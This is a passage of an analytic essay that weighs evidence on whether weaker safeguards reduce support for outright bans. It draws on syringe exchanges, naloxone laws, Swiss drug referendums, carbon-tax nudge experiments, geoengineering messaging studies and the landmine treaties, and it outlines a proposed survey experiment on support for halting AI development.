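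The main dispute is over fentanyl. It reached the US drug supply in 2013, and 55 of the 79 counties opened their exchanges between then and 2016. Those later openings account for most of the rise in deaths. Packham argues that exchanges do more harm when the drugs in circulation are deadlier, because each extra injection is then more likely to kill. The rival explanation is that fentanyl was killing people in these counties regardless of the exchanges, and that officials opened exchanges where they expected drug problems to worsen. McKenna, in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments*, raised the objection about fentanyl's timing and questioned whether the right explanation was moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risks when something protects you from the consequences.

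Packham's checks only partly resolve this. Comparing counties within the same state and year controls for anything that affected a whole state at once, but not for fentanyl reaching one county a year or two before the next. Packham also tested whether a county's economic and demographic characteristics predicted an opening, and found a significant link only with population size. These tests did not include fentanyl supply, the obvious alternative explanation. The comparison with neighbouring counties is the most reassuring check, because dealers operate across county lines.

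Packham also had no direct measure of drug use. Overdose deaths can rise because people inject more or because the same injections have become more dangerous. Emergency visits can rise because friends have learned to recognise an overdose and call for help, and Packham allows that some of the extra visits may be cases where a death was averted. Packham looked more closely at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, where only 1 per cent of clients accepted a referral to treatment. Packham leans towards the view that if exchanges do push deaths up where fentanyl is common and treatment is scarce, the remedy might be more treatment places rather than fewer needles. The study does not prove risk compensation, but it is the best reason to doubt the older consensus that exchanges cause none.

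### The dispute over naloxone laws

Risk compensation should be easier to detect with naloxone, because naloxone acts on the danger users fear most. In their working paper *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) used the different times at which US states widened access to naloxone to study the effects. After the laws, they found more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, but no fall in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, deaths rose by 14 per cent. Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard to Get?* quotes their explanation that each use had become less risky, but the number of uses had increased enough to leave deaths unchanged.

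The benefit is cancelled when (1 + g)(1 − r) = 1, where g is the growth in drug use and r is the reduction in the risk of death per use. If naloxone cut that risk by 20 per cent, drug use would have to grow by 25 per cent to cancel the benefit. That would be a very large response to a drug that works only when someone else is there to give it.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) kept the main findings in the published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, but dropped "moral hazard" from the title. They conclude that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but may do little to reduce total deaths without other measures.

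Other economists reached the opposite result. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, used death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that naloxone laws were associated with 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid deaths. They also found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Their data end in 2014, when fentanyl was just starting to spread, so they don't show whether these findings held afterwards.

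In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) re-examined the study and argues that the origin of its Google search data cannot be verified, some of its dates for the laws are wrong, and its statistical tests are invalid. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids and concluded that the claim of moral hazard "lacks empirical support". *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, a 2024 study of rules that let pharmacies supply naloxone without an individual prescription, is also consistent with the earlier work against that claim.

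Emergency visits are a doubtful measure of drug use. Someone who survives one overdose can have another, so a drug that saves lives could raise the count without anybody using more. Naloxone training could also lower the count. In the 2009 article on training opioid users, people with naloxone training called the emergency services to 10 to 31 per cent of overdoses, compared with 30 to 50 per cent for untrained witnesses. On present evidence, naloxone probably causes close to no increase in drug use. It is still unclear whether syringe exchanges increase drug use in areas with a lot of fentanyl.

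### Switzerland voted on both questions in one day

If safer-use services weaken support for drug prohibition, the effect should be visible in Switzerland. The country had large open drug scenes in the early 1990s. Cities, cantons and the federal government responded with a "four pillars" policy of prevention, treatment, harm reduction and repression (policing and punishment). From 1994, doctors also prescribed heroin to a small number of people with severe addiction. The government credited the policy with clearing most of the open scenes and with a considerable fall in drug deaths in the booklet it sent to every voter (Swiss Federal Council, 2008).

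On 30 November 2008 Swiss voters decided on two changes to drug law. One wrote the four pillars into the narcotics act and made heroin treatment permanent. The other, a citizens' initiative, would have ended penalties for using cannabis and growing it for personal use, and would have required the federal government to regulate the trade. According to the official count in the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2008* (2009), the heroin law passed by 1,541,928 votes to 722,992 (68.1 per cent in favour), and the cannabis initiative failed by 1,457,900 to 846,985 (63.3 per cent against). Every canton approved the law and rejected the initiative.

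Of the about 2.38 million people who voted that day, at least 600,000 must have both approved heroin treatment and voted to keep the penalties for cannabis. In the canton of Zurich, 72 per cent backed the heroin law and 57 per cent opposed the cannabis initiative.

Cannabis differs from heroin, which may limit the comparison, but the Swiss had also voted on heroin. The Examiner's *Swiss Voters Reject Legalisation of Heroin and Other Narcotics* (1998) reported that 74 per cent rejected a constitutional amendment to end penalties for using any drug. The vote came four years after heroin treatment began, and voters approved the treatment a year later. A large part of the Swiss public evidently saw no conflict between punishing drug use and making it less deadly.

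In 2001 the Swiss government proposed a single reform that would have secured heroin treatment and stopped punishing cannabis use. The lower house rejected it in June 2004 because of the cannabis clause. Parliament then dropped cannabis and kept the parts that could win a majority. *Volk bestätigt liberale Drogenpolitik* (Schweizer, 2019) recounts an argument over whether heroin should stay on the list of banned substances. The government thought it absurd to ban a substance that the same act treated as a medicine. The upper house agreed and took heroin off the list, but the lower house put it back, and the final law both bans heroin and provides for its prescription. Parliament secured heroin treatment only after separating it from the proposal to weaken the cannabis ban.

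The law did narrow the ban a little, opening the way for cannabis-based medicines, which had been completely illegal, and for heroin as a painkiller. The government that defended the four pillars had wanted to decriminalise cannabis use in 2001, and the upper house rejected the 2008 initiative by only 19 votes to 18. Schweizer attributes this shift in official opinion to the failure of repression in the preceding years, not to the success of the services. The initiative's sponsors did not cite heroin treatment in the voter booklet. They argued that the ban on cannabis didn't work and that regulation would control the market better.

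Support for prohibition might have been even higher without the services. Alternatively, the services may have protected the ban. Open drug scenes were the most visible sign that the existing law had failed, and once they were gone there was less pressure to replace it.

### Where the services lost ground

Opponents of the Swiss law argued in the voter booklet that the policy was a path to the legalisation of narcotics, a legal version of the "wrong message" argument. They also objected to the cost and warned that cantons would have to set up injecting rooms, which would attract dealers. Schweizer adds that opponents in parliament thought it immoral for the state to hand out "poison". They unsuccessfully sought a policy aimed strictly at abstinence.

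American opponents have had more success. R Street Institute's *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* describes opposition in almost every part of the country and on both sides of politics. In 2024 Idaho repealed the law that authorised its syringe programmes, and Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill that would have let communities approve them. Pueblo, Colorado, banned exchanges, though the courts later overturned the ban. San Francisco now requires programmes that distribute supplies to also offer counselling or connect people to treatment.

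Federal policy moved the same way. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the health department to stop certain grants from funding harm reduction, on the ground that it only facilitates illegal drug use. In June 2026 CU Anschutz, the medical campus of the University of Colorado, reported on a simulation of cuts of 11 to 80 per cent to syringe programmes. In the worst case, the cuts led to 39,600 additional deaths among people who inject drugs over five years. Psychiatric News' *Federal Funding Cuts to Syringe Service Programs May Result in 56000 Deaths* (2026) gives a much higher figure in its headline. Both figures are projections about people who inject drugs, so they cannot show whether the programmes lead more people to start.

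National Review cited an early draft of Packham's paper as a reason to oppose needle exchanges, according to the Cato Institute's *New NBER Working Paper Confirms Needle Exchange Programs Reduce HIV*. The Cato article defended exchanges by pointing to the paper's other finding, that they reduce HIV.

In all of these cases the services were being cut back while the drug laws remained in force, the opposite of what the critics predict. Opponents of the IUCN moratorium cited existing guidance to argue that a ban was unnecessary, whereas opponents of American exchanges cite the drug ban to argue that the services are wrong. Drug prohibition is already law and is backed by police forces and voters, so when it seems to conflict with a safeguard, supporters of the safeguard usually have to justify it.

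Oregon and British Columbia are the best cases for the critics, because both had a long history of harm reduction and then relaxed the ban. Vancouver's first official supervised injecting site opened in 2003, twenty years before the province began a pilot that removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of hard drugs. Oregon voters approved a similar change in 2020. The services may have weakened the ban, but many of the people who campaigned for them also wanted decriminalisation, so the two would tend to appear in the same places even if neither caused the other. Switzerland had the same kinds of services and voted against decriminalisation.

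Oregon's legislature restored criminal penalties in 2024, and British Columbia let its pilot end in January 2026. Overdose deaths were a major reason support fell, and researchers still disagree about what caused them. In *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it beforehand. They did the same for Washington, where a court ruling had ended penalties for possession. They estimate about 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington between 2021 and 2023.

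Fentanyl is again the rival explanation. It reached the western states late, and Scientific American reported that fentanyl deaths there were rising quickly while the national total was starting to fall. Researchers can adjust for this by using fentanyl's share of the drugs that police seize and send to laboratories. But Hall and colleagues point out that when police stop arresting people for possession, they seize less of every other drug, so fentanyl's share rises even if the supply hasn't changed. The adjustment then removes part of the effect that researchers are trying to measure. When Hall and colleagues used other measures of fentanyl, they still found more overdose deaths.

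The Canadian evidence has similar problems. In *Debunking bad science and statistics with Doctors for Safer Drug Policy* (2025), PAN, a network of community health groups in British Columbia, criticises a study which found that overdose hospitalisations in the province rose after an earlier policy, with no change in deaths, and rose further after decriminalisation. PAN objects to the study's use of six other provinces as the comparison.

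If Hall and colleagues are right, the harm came from lifting penalties, which is a different policy from handing out needles or naloxone. Their result provides little evidence about whether a safeguard is dangerous while the ban stays in force. It does suggest that increased harm can build political support for a ban, since deaths and disorder in the streets helped bring penalties back in Oregon.

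### How far the drug evidence carries

Most people who run or defend these services do not campaign for prohibition, and many want to end it. So a needle exchange is rarely fallback guidance in the strict sense, and the drug cases cannot show whether campaigners lose credibility when they publish safety advice while asking for a ban. The Swiss government is a closer comparison because it funded both clean needles and drug policing under one policy. But it was defending an established law, which is easier than asking for a new one.

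Drug users are individuals, often dependent on the drug, who bear much of the danger themselves. A clean needle or a dose of naloxone makes injecting safer for the person who decides whether to inject, so risk compensation gives at least some reason to expect more of it. But when a company or a state runs an activity that endangers other people, most safeguards cost the operator money and give it little protection, which taken alone should discourage the activity. Safeguards would have to increase the activity some other way, for example by reassuring investors or making a licence easier to get, and overdose counts cannot measure that.

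Addiction probably also makes drug use less responsive to safer-use services. Someone addicted to heroin will inject today whether or not a clean needle is available, while a firm can put off a project for years and start it once the rules are clear. A finding that these services cause little or no growth in drug use is therefore only weak evidence that published safeguards won't cause an industry to grow.

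The Swiss votes are limited evidence about calls for a new ban because drugs were already illegal. People who wanted to keep them illegal in 2008 needed only to vote no, and the law stayed as it was. Campaigners for a new ban have to persuade a government to act, and a slight loss of urgency may be enough to stop them, even if it would make no difference to an existing law.

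## Experiments on whether a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one

Unlike the Swiss drug votes, randomised survey experiments can test whether a call for a new measure loses support once people hear about a weaker one. Most of these experiments concern climate policy, and the stronger measure is usually a carbon tax, which makes pollution more expensive but does not ban it.

### A green default against a carbon tax

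In 2019 Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein published six experiments in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. A nudge is a policy that steers people towards an option while leaving them free to refuse it. Their nudge would make large electricity companies enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customer opted out. The stronger measure was a tax of 40 dollars per ton of carbon. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* the researchers recall that Richard Thaler, the economist best known for promoting nudges, complained that the only reference for a conflict between nudges and stronger measures was a newspaper opinion piece, which Loewenstein had co-written.

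The first experiment had 201 American participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read about both measures, rated how effective and painful each would be, and then imagined themselves as policymakers. One group could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70 per cent passed it. The other group could pass the tax, the default, both or neither, and 55 per cent passed the tax, alone or with the default. Both groups had read about the default, so the drop came from being able to choose it.

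The later experiments tested other explanations. People might dislike passing two policies at once, so the second experiment offered some respondents an unrelated nudge that enrolled employees in a pension by default. Support for the tax did not change. In the third, the researchers varied the order, so that some people decided on the tax before reading about the default and others decided on the default first. They also ran a parallel version with the pension default and higher social security contributions as the two policies. They then repeated the order test with 641 graduates of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, 54 per cent of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

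| Comparison (people in it) | Backed the stronger measure when alone or first, % | Backed it when the weaker measure was available or came first, % | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, green default (201) | 70 | 55 | Yes |
| Same, repeated (401) | 72 | 63 | No |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed (399) | 46 | 38 | No |
| Costs stressed again, green default (402) | 45 | 26 | Yes |
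| Costs stressed again, unrelated pension default (400) | 44 | 44 | No |
| Carbon tax, order varied (409) | 61 | 43 | Yes |
| Social security, order varied (401) | 59 | 41 | Yes |
| Carbon tax, policy graduates (321) | 76 | 59 | Yes |
| Social security, policy graduates (320) | 64 | 54 | No |
| Carbon tax, final experiment (379) | 70 | 60 | No |

Support for the stronger measure fell by 8 to 19 points in all nine comparisons where the two measures addressed the same problem. Four of those falls could individually be due to chance, but groups of about 200 people can reliably detect only a gap of around 14 points, and nine falls out of nine are unlikely to be due to chance. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the default, which was about 86 per cent in either order.

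The final experiment tested a way to keep the default from reducing support for the tax. Respondents had tended to rate the default as at least as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions far less. So the researchers told one group that such defaults shift only a fraction of people, that home electricity accounts for a small part of emissions, and that the policy would therefore achieve very little. In that group 72 per cent backed the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw the default first without the warning and 70 per cent of those who saw the tax first. Support for the default hardly changed (79 per cent against 82). They told another group that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes, and 73 per cent of that group backed the tax.

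The revenue message may have made the tax more popular in itself, since no group heard it without seeing the default first. The warning about the default is better evidence because it contained nothing in the tax's favour. It is also the result that campaigners would most like to copy, but they could honestly give such a warning about a safeguard that removes 5 per cent of the harm, not one that removes half. The warning would probably protect support for the ban, but a safeguard that weak is hardly worth publishing.

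These experiments only loosely resemble fallback guidance, because respondents could pass the default into law themselves, while readers of a campaigner's safety manual have nothing to vote on. The experiments that varied the order of the measures come closest, because people approved the weaker measure and then considered the stronger one, as a minister might.

### Energy-saving habits and attempts to find the effect elsewhere

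Seth Werfel reported a similar effect in 2017, in a Japanese survey about saving energy at home. Completing a checklist of energy-saving actions made people less willing to support higher carbon taxes, according to *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025). Werfel's explanation was that people who feel enough progress has been made see less need for government to act. The weaker measure here was something respondents had already done, and the checklist only reminded them of it.

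*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022) reports a comparable test with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste, and then all of them rated possible national policies, such as higher petrol prices and pest control. According to a description of the study by Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, the reading reduced support for climate policy and was less likely to reduce support for biodiversity policy.

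*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examined attention rather than approval. In two experiments, 1,800 people read about either policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, or policies aimed at the whole system, such as taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual policies proposed more of them and were more likely to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to give money to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. If this carries over to bans, a campaigner who talks mostly about safe handling may lead an audience to think about careful users and overlook legislation.

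Ghasemi and colleagues then found no such effect in Iran or Australia. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten climate policies. Eight, five or two of the ten were lifestyle measures, depending on the group, and the rest were government action. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public rated only lifestyle measures, rated only government measures, or took a science quiz. Support for government policy, the perceived need for systemic change and beliefs about the government's responsibility did not differ between groups.

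This is evidence against a universal effect, but weaker than the title implies. With about 100 people per group, each sample in the first experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the size Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein measured across their environmental experiments. The second experiment had a good chance of detecting it, so its null result is stronger evidence. But its respondents rated long lists and never had to decide on a particular weak measure before a particular strong one. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less inclined than Americans or Japanese to see the two kinds of policy as competing.

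American results vary too. Sparkman, Attari and Weber report in *Moderating spillover* that thinking about one's own green behaviour "rarely harms policy support". It did so only in particular circumstances, such as when the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. Reflecting on how that behaviour fitted one's values could raise support. A 2021 meta-analysis by Geiger and colleagues found no consistent effect in either direction, but it covered spillover between environmental behaviours, not support for laws.

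A carbon tax raises respondents' own heating bills, so a painless alternative is tempting. A moratorium on releasing engineered mosquitoes would place no noticeable burden on most voters, so they have less reason to look for an alternative. If a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one because people want to avoid the burden, the climate experiments probably overstate the loss of support for bans like the moratorium. They may not overstate it for a ban on a product that people use every day.

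### Learning about solar geoengineering

Some scientists study ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most prominently by releasing sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. Many of them also want deep cuts in emissions, so they are in a similar position to campaigners who publish safeguards for a technology they want banned. Critics fear that people who hear about the technique will stop caring about emissions.

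Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, ran an experiment with 2,509 Americans. Everyone read a short explanation of global warming. One group then read about cutting emissions, another about solar geoengineering with its risks and benefits, a third read both texts, and a fourth read nothing more. All four rated eight climate policies. People had taken in the geoengineering text, since about 70 per cent of those who read it later recognised geoengineering as something experts consider promising, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. Reading it did not reduce support for cutting emissions, as the estimated effects were all slightly positive and none was statistically significant.

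Attitudes did shift, but in the opposite direction to the one critics feared. Readers became more worried that delay would force the world to use "unproven technologies with harmful consequences", and less confident that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts. Researchers call this the "clarion call" effect, in which learning about a drastic remedy makes the problem seem more serious. In an earlier German study, by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz in 2016, people who learned about geoengineering were willing to pay more to offset their emissions. Cherry and colleagues found in 2021 that learning about it raised support for a carbon tax among Americans with egalitarian and communitarian views. Antoan and colleagues criticize both analyses for adjusting for answers that people gave after reading the text, which may have weakened the protection that random assignment gives.

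Two large studies measured behaviour, not just opinions. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo gave 2,284 Americans the chance to donate to climate charities and click through to climate petitions. They found that information about solar radiation management had no significant effect on donations, petition clicks or support for a carbon tax. Merk and Wagner showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured support for a large environmental charity. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference unless the messenger or the framing was extreme.

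The main result on the critics' side also depended on framing. In a 2019 study by Raimi and colleagues, people who read a highly optimistic account of geoengineering, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more", became less supportive of emission cuts. A more moderate account had no such effect. Antoan and colleagues cite no meta-analysis that pools the geoengineering experiments. Taken together, the experiments point to an average effect near zero for balanced information and a loss of support for emission cuts when messages oversell geoengineering.

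The geoengineering result differs from the carbon tax result, possibly for two reasons. First, spraying acid into the sky is alarming, so it may remind people of the danger of climate change, which a pleasant green electricity plan may let them forget. Second, most people in the geoengineering studies only read about the technique, whereas respondents in the carbon tax studies could pass the weaker measure or had just decided on it. The second explanation is incomplete, since the New Zealand respondents also only read a text and still became less supportive. But both explanations fit the idea that safeguards reduce support for a ban most when they are a finished alternative on the same ballot, and least when they read as a list of things that could go wrong.

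People may fear this effect more often than it occurs. In incentivised games run by Andrews, Delton and Kline, people playing policymakers expected others to reduce their efforts if geoengineering was available, but the participants did not do so. The expectation still discouraged the policymakers from using geoengineering. Officials may likewise hold back useful safeguards for fear of a public reaction that would not happen.

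### When a more extreme group makes a moderate one popular

Conversely, a call for a ban might make regulation look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect of radical flanks in two experiments with a total of 2,772 people.

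The first experiment used invented animal rights groups whose agendas resemble the choice between safeguards and a ban. Some participants read about a group that wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others read about one that wanted to end the use of animals for food. The researchers separately varied the group's tactics, from peaceful marches to blocking offices and dousing delivery trucks with animal blood. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group. Participants supported the moderate group more if the first group had used radical tactics. The increase was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and was about the same in the second experiment, on the climate movement.

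Demanding an end to animal farming, by contrast, did not change support for the moderate group. It lowered support for the group that made the demand, which averaged 2.53 when the group wanted abolition and 4.46 when it wanted better farms.

Evidence that radical tactics help moderates is unsettled. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found in a British study with 485 people that a violent group raised support for a peaceful one by about half a standard deviation. In their American study, with 455 people, the contrast lowered support for the radicals instead. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). This result makes an effect of half a standard deviation look unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out the much smaller effect that Simpson and colleagues reported.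 *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which blocking traffic, damaging property and similar tactics lowered support for the cause as a whole.

None of these experiments combined both demands in one organisation, so what follows is inference. The benefit to moderates depends on a contrast between two groups, and an organisation that asks for a ban and also publishes safeguards gives its audience only one group to judge. Its safeguards might make it look more reasonable than a group that only wants a ban. But its call for a ban might also lower the standing of the safeguards, and the gap between 2.53 and 4.46 suggests that this risk is considerable. Dividing the work between two organisations avoids that risk, but any benefit from contrast then goes to the moderate group and its weaker measure. That suits people who mainly want some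 protection, but it may reduce support for the ban.

### The missing experiment on AI

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see a proposed ban on AI development, a proposal to regulate AI, or both. A poll that asks only about a pause cannot show whether offering regulation reduces support for it, because the poll has no comparison group.

A suitable study would need four groups, all reading the same proposal to halt the training of more powerful AI systems:

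1. The proposal, with safety rules for an unrelated product, so that everyone reads the same amount.
2. The proposal, with AI safeguards published by the same campaign.
3. The proposal, with identical safeguards published by an AI company.
4. The proposal, with the campaign's safeguards and a true statement of the risks they leave uncovered.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether fallback guidance reduces support for the ban, and the third would show whether the publisher matters. The fourth would repeat the carbon tax remedy. Respondents should vote yes or no on the halt and then be able to sign a real petition or write to a legislator, since people can say they support a measure without acting on it. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

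If half of the first group backed the halt, such a study would need about 1,560 people per group, or some 6,200 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 45 per cent. Groups of 200, as in most of the carbon tax experiments, would probably miss a drop of that size. A smaller version with legislative staff would also be worth running, even if it could detect only a big effect, because staff are the people who would swap a ban for a set of rules.

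### From survey answers to laws

Survey answers predict legislation poorly. In the carbon tax experiments, about 70 per cent of respondents passed the tax when it was the only option, yet carbon taxes remain rare. When the researchers added that the tax would raise the price of transport, heating and electricity, support fell from 72 to 46 per cent with no nudge on offer, about three times the drop that the default nudge caused in the same experiment. In a real campaign, opponents of the tax would emphasise these price rises.

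The effect of a drop in support on a law also depends on how much support there was to begin with. Only two of the nine drops in the table, both in the order experiment with 1,208 people, would have turned a majority into a minority. A far smaller drop would have changed the result in a vote as close as the IUCN's.

People also misjudge weak measures in surveys. In *Social distancing in networks* (2020), an interactive online experiment on behaviour in an epidemic, fines made participants keep their distance, while nudges had little effect. Afterwards, participants overestimated how well the nudges had worked, judging by their own choices in the experiment. This supports the explanation Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein give for their results, but it also means that respondents' quick judgements of two policies may change with more experience of either.

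Sunstein (2023), a legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler, goes further and concludes that there is no empirical support for the claim that measures aimed at individuals make systemic reform less likely. That is fair as a statement about laws, since none of the experiments showed an actual reform being lost, but too strong if it means there is no evidence at all. Policy graduates with experience in government were also significantly less likely to back the tax or the social security rise after considering the nudge first. However, only about one in seven of the graduates the researchers contacted completed the survey, and their decisions were also hypothetical.

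Some researchers think weaker measures can instead increase support for stronger ones. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Cherry and Kallbekken (2023) argue that measures aimed at individuals can make stronger policies more feasible when governments design them as one package, as Switzerland did with its four-pillar drug policy. For a call to ban something, the equivalent would be a single bill containing the ban and the safeguards that apply until it takes effect. The minister would then have no separate weaker measure to pass.

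Policy also responds to things that survey texts leave out, such as research results. Critics of ocean iron fertilisation (adding iron to the sea so that plankton absorb carbon dioxide) warned that field research would weaken the will to cut emissions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* recounts that more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether the technique worked and raised concerns about side effects, and that policymakers and funders turned to other methods. The technique lost support because the results were discouraging, and the critics might have been right if the trials had gone well.

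## Rules for safer landmines and cluster munitions as rivals to a ban

Governments have twice faced a real version of the choice in the carbon tax experiments, between a modest rule that was ready to adopt and a strong one that many powerful states opposed. The first case was anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Governments agreed on safety rules for them in 1996, and most later joined a ban. The second was cluster munitions, bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. The ban on these came first, in 2008, and some governments then tried to add a weaker treaty.

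The weaker rules are not fallback guidance in the strict sense, because diplomats negotiated them and the main campaigners for a ban refused to treat them as a substitute. But they still show whether governments will settle for safeguards when a ban is within reach. The landmine rules also show what protection remains when a country abandons a ban.

### What the 1996 protocol required

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, and its members now also discuss autonomous weapons. Its revised protocol on mines, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, lets armies use anti-personnel mines under certain conditions.

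Every anti-personnel mine must give off a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that from 8 grammes of iron in a single lump. This rule is aimed at plastic mines, which clearance teams struggle to find. Manufacturers must build the metal into mines made after 1 January 1997, while armies can attach it to older mines before laying them.

Mines delivered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves and have a backup that permanently disables them, such as a battery that runs flat. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 could leave up to 1,000 armed after a month and 10 after four months.

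Mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless the army fences and marks the minefield, keeps soldiers watching it and clears it before leaving. Inside such a field, an army may lay ordinary mines that stay dangerous for decades. If enemy action drives the army out, it doesn't have to maintain the fence or clear the mines until it regains control.

States could also postpone the self-destruction rules, and the detectability rule for older mines, for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. According to the United Nations' list of parties and declarations, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, China, Pakistan and Russia postponed both, and Ukraine postponed the self-destruction rules.

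### Why it looked like the strictest deal possible

More than 40 states already supported a total ban when the review ended. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe "widespread dismay" at the outcome, although many people welcomed particular improvements. Both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wanted a total ban, as did the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups.

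The Red Cross also objected to the word "primarily" in the protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which covers mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present, close by or touching them. It feared that a government could claim some other primary purpose for a weapon that was plainly an anti-personnel mine.

Even so, many diplomats thought the protocol was the strictest agreement they could get. The CCW worked by consensus, so any state that relied on mines could block a stricter text. Rutherford (1999) notes in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that a ban could not even get onto the agenda in 1996. The main alternative, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, also needed consensus. Mexico led a group that kept landmines off the Conference's agenda in 1997, partly because it wanted nuclear disarmament to come first and partly because it expected a ban to take longer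 there.

### From Geneva to Ottawa in nineteen months

As the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. Fifty states took part in Ottawa in October 1996, and 24 more observed. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The invitation surprised the delegations, since only about 50 governments had publicly backed a worldwide ban.

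Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to negotiate a ban. Further meetings followed in Vienna and Bonn, then in Brussels, where 97 states signed a declaration that committed them to the essential elements of a ban. Only those states could vote at the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. If they failed to agree on a point, they could settle it by a two-thirds majority.

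Rutherford reports that the delegates never took a vote, but the possibility of one was enough to deter states from proposing changes that few others would support. The conference finished in under three weeks, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. They committed never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They also had to destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, with extensions for badly affected countries.

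The ban took effect on 1 March 1999, three months after the weaker 1996 protocol. The protocol was not yet in force when governments signed the ban, so nobody could have judged how well its rules worked in practice.

### Whether the weak protocol blocked the ban or drove it

Some evidence suggests that the weak result helped the campaign. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), attributes the Ottawa treaty to the failure to agree a total prohibition in 1996. Maslen and Herby say that Canada called its meeting to keep up momentum. But the ban already had a sizeable coalition behind it in May 1996. If only five governments had wanted a ban, they could have been just as disappointed and achieved nothing. Other events helped too, including the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in August 1997, which brought the negotiations extensive press coverage.

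The case that the protocol blocked the ban is weak for most countries. Human Rights Watch told CCW members in 2006 that 76 of the 86 parties to the 1996 protocol had also joined the ban. Some had used the protocol to announce stricter policies. When Hungary joined the protocol in January 1998, it turned down the nine-year postponement, promised to destroy its stockpile and restated its support for a total ban.

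The protocol could have replaced a ban for the ten remaining states, but probably not for the United States. President Clinton had championed a ban early on, and in September 1997, sixteen months after the protocol was settled, American negotiators were still seeking terms on which they could sign one. They would have had little reason to do so if Washington had thought the protocol was enough. Its military plans, above all for Korea, kept it from signing.

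The protocol affected the ban's wording. Austria's first draft copied the protocol's ambiguous definition of an anti-personnel mine, and opinion in Vienna was about evenly split on whether to keep it. The Red Cross and the campaigners had the ambiguous word, "primarily", removed from the second draft, after which Sweden and the United Kingdom worried about the mismatch with the protocol. The final treaty still used the protocol's definition of "transfer" word for word. When some states wanted looser clearance duties, the Red Cross pointed to the protocol's duty to clear mines after hostilities and asked them not to weaken it. The protocol therefore gave the drafters useful text and a minimum standard, but also a loophole that campaigners had to work to remove.

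### The American case for self-destructing mines

The United States went to Oslo with five linked demands: an exception for Korea, a later start date, a changed definition, tougher verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. The new definition would have exempted anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the minefield. Convention supporters refused the package, mainly because they wanted a ban without exceptions.

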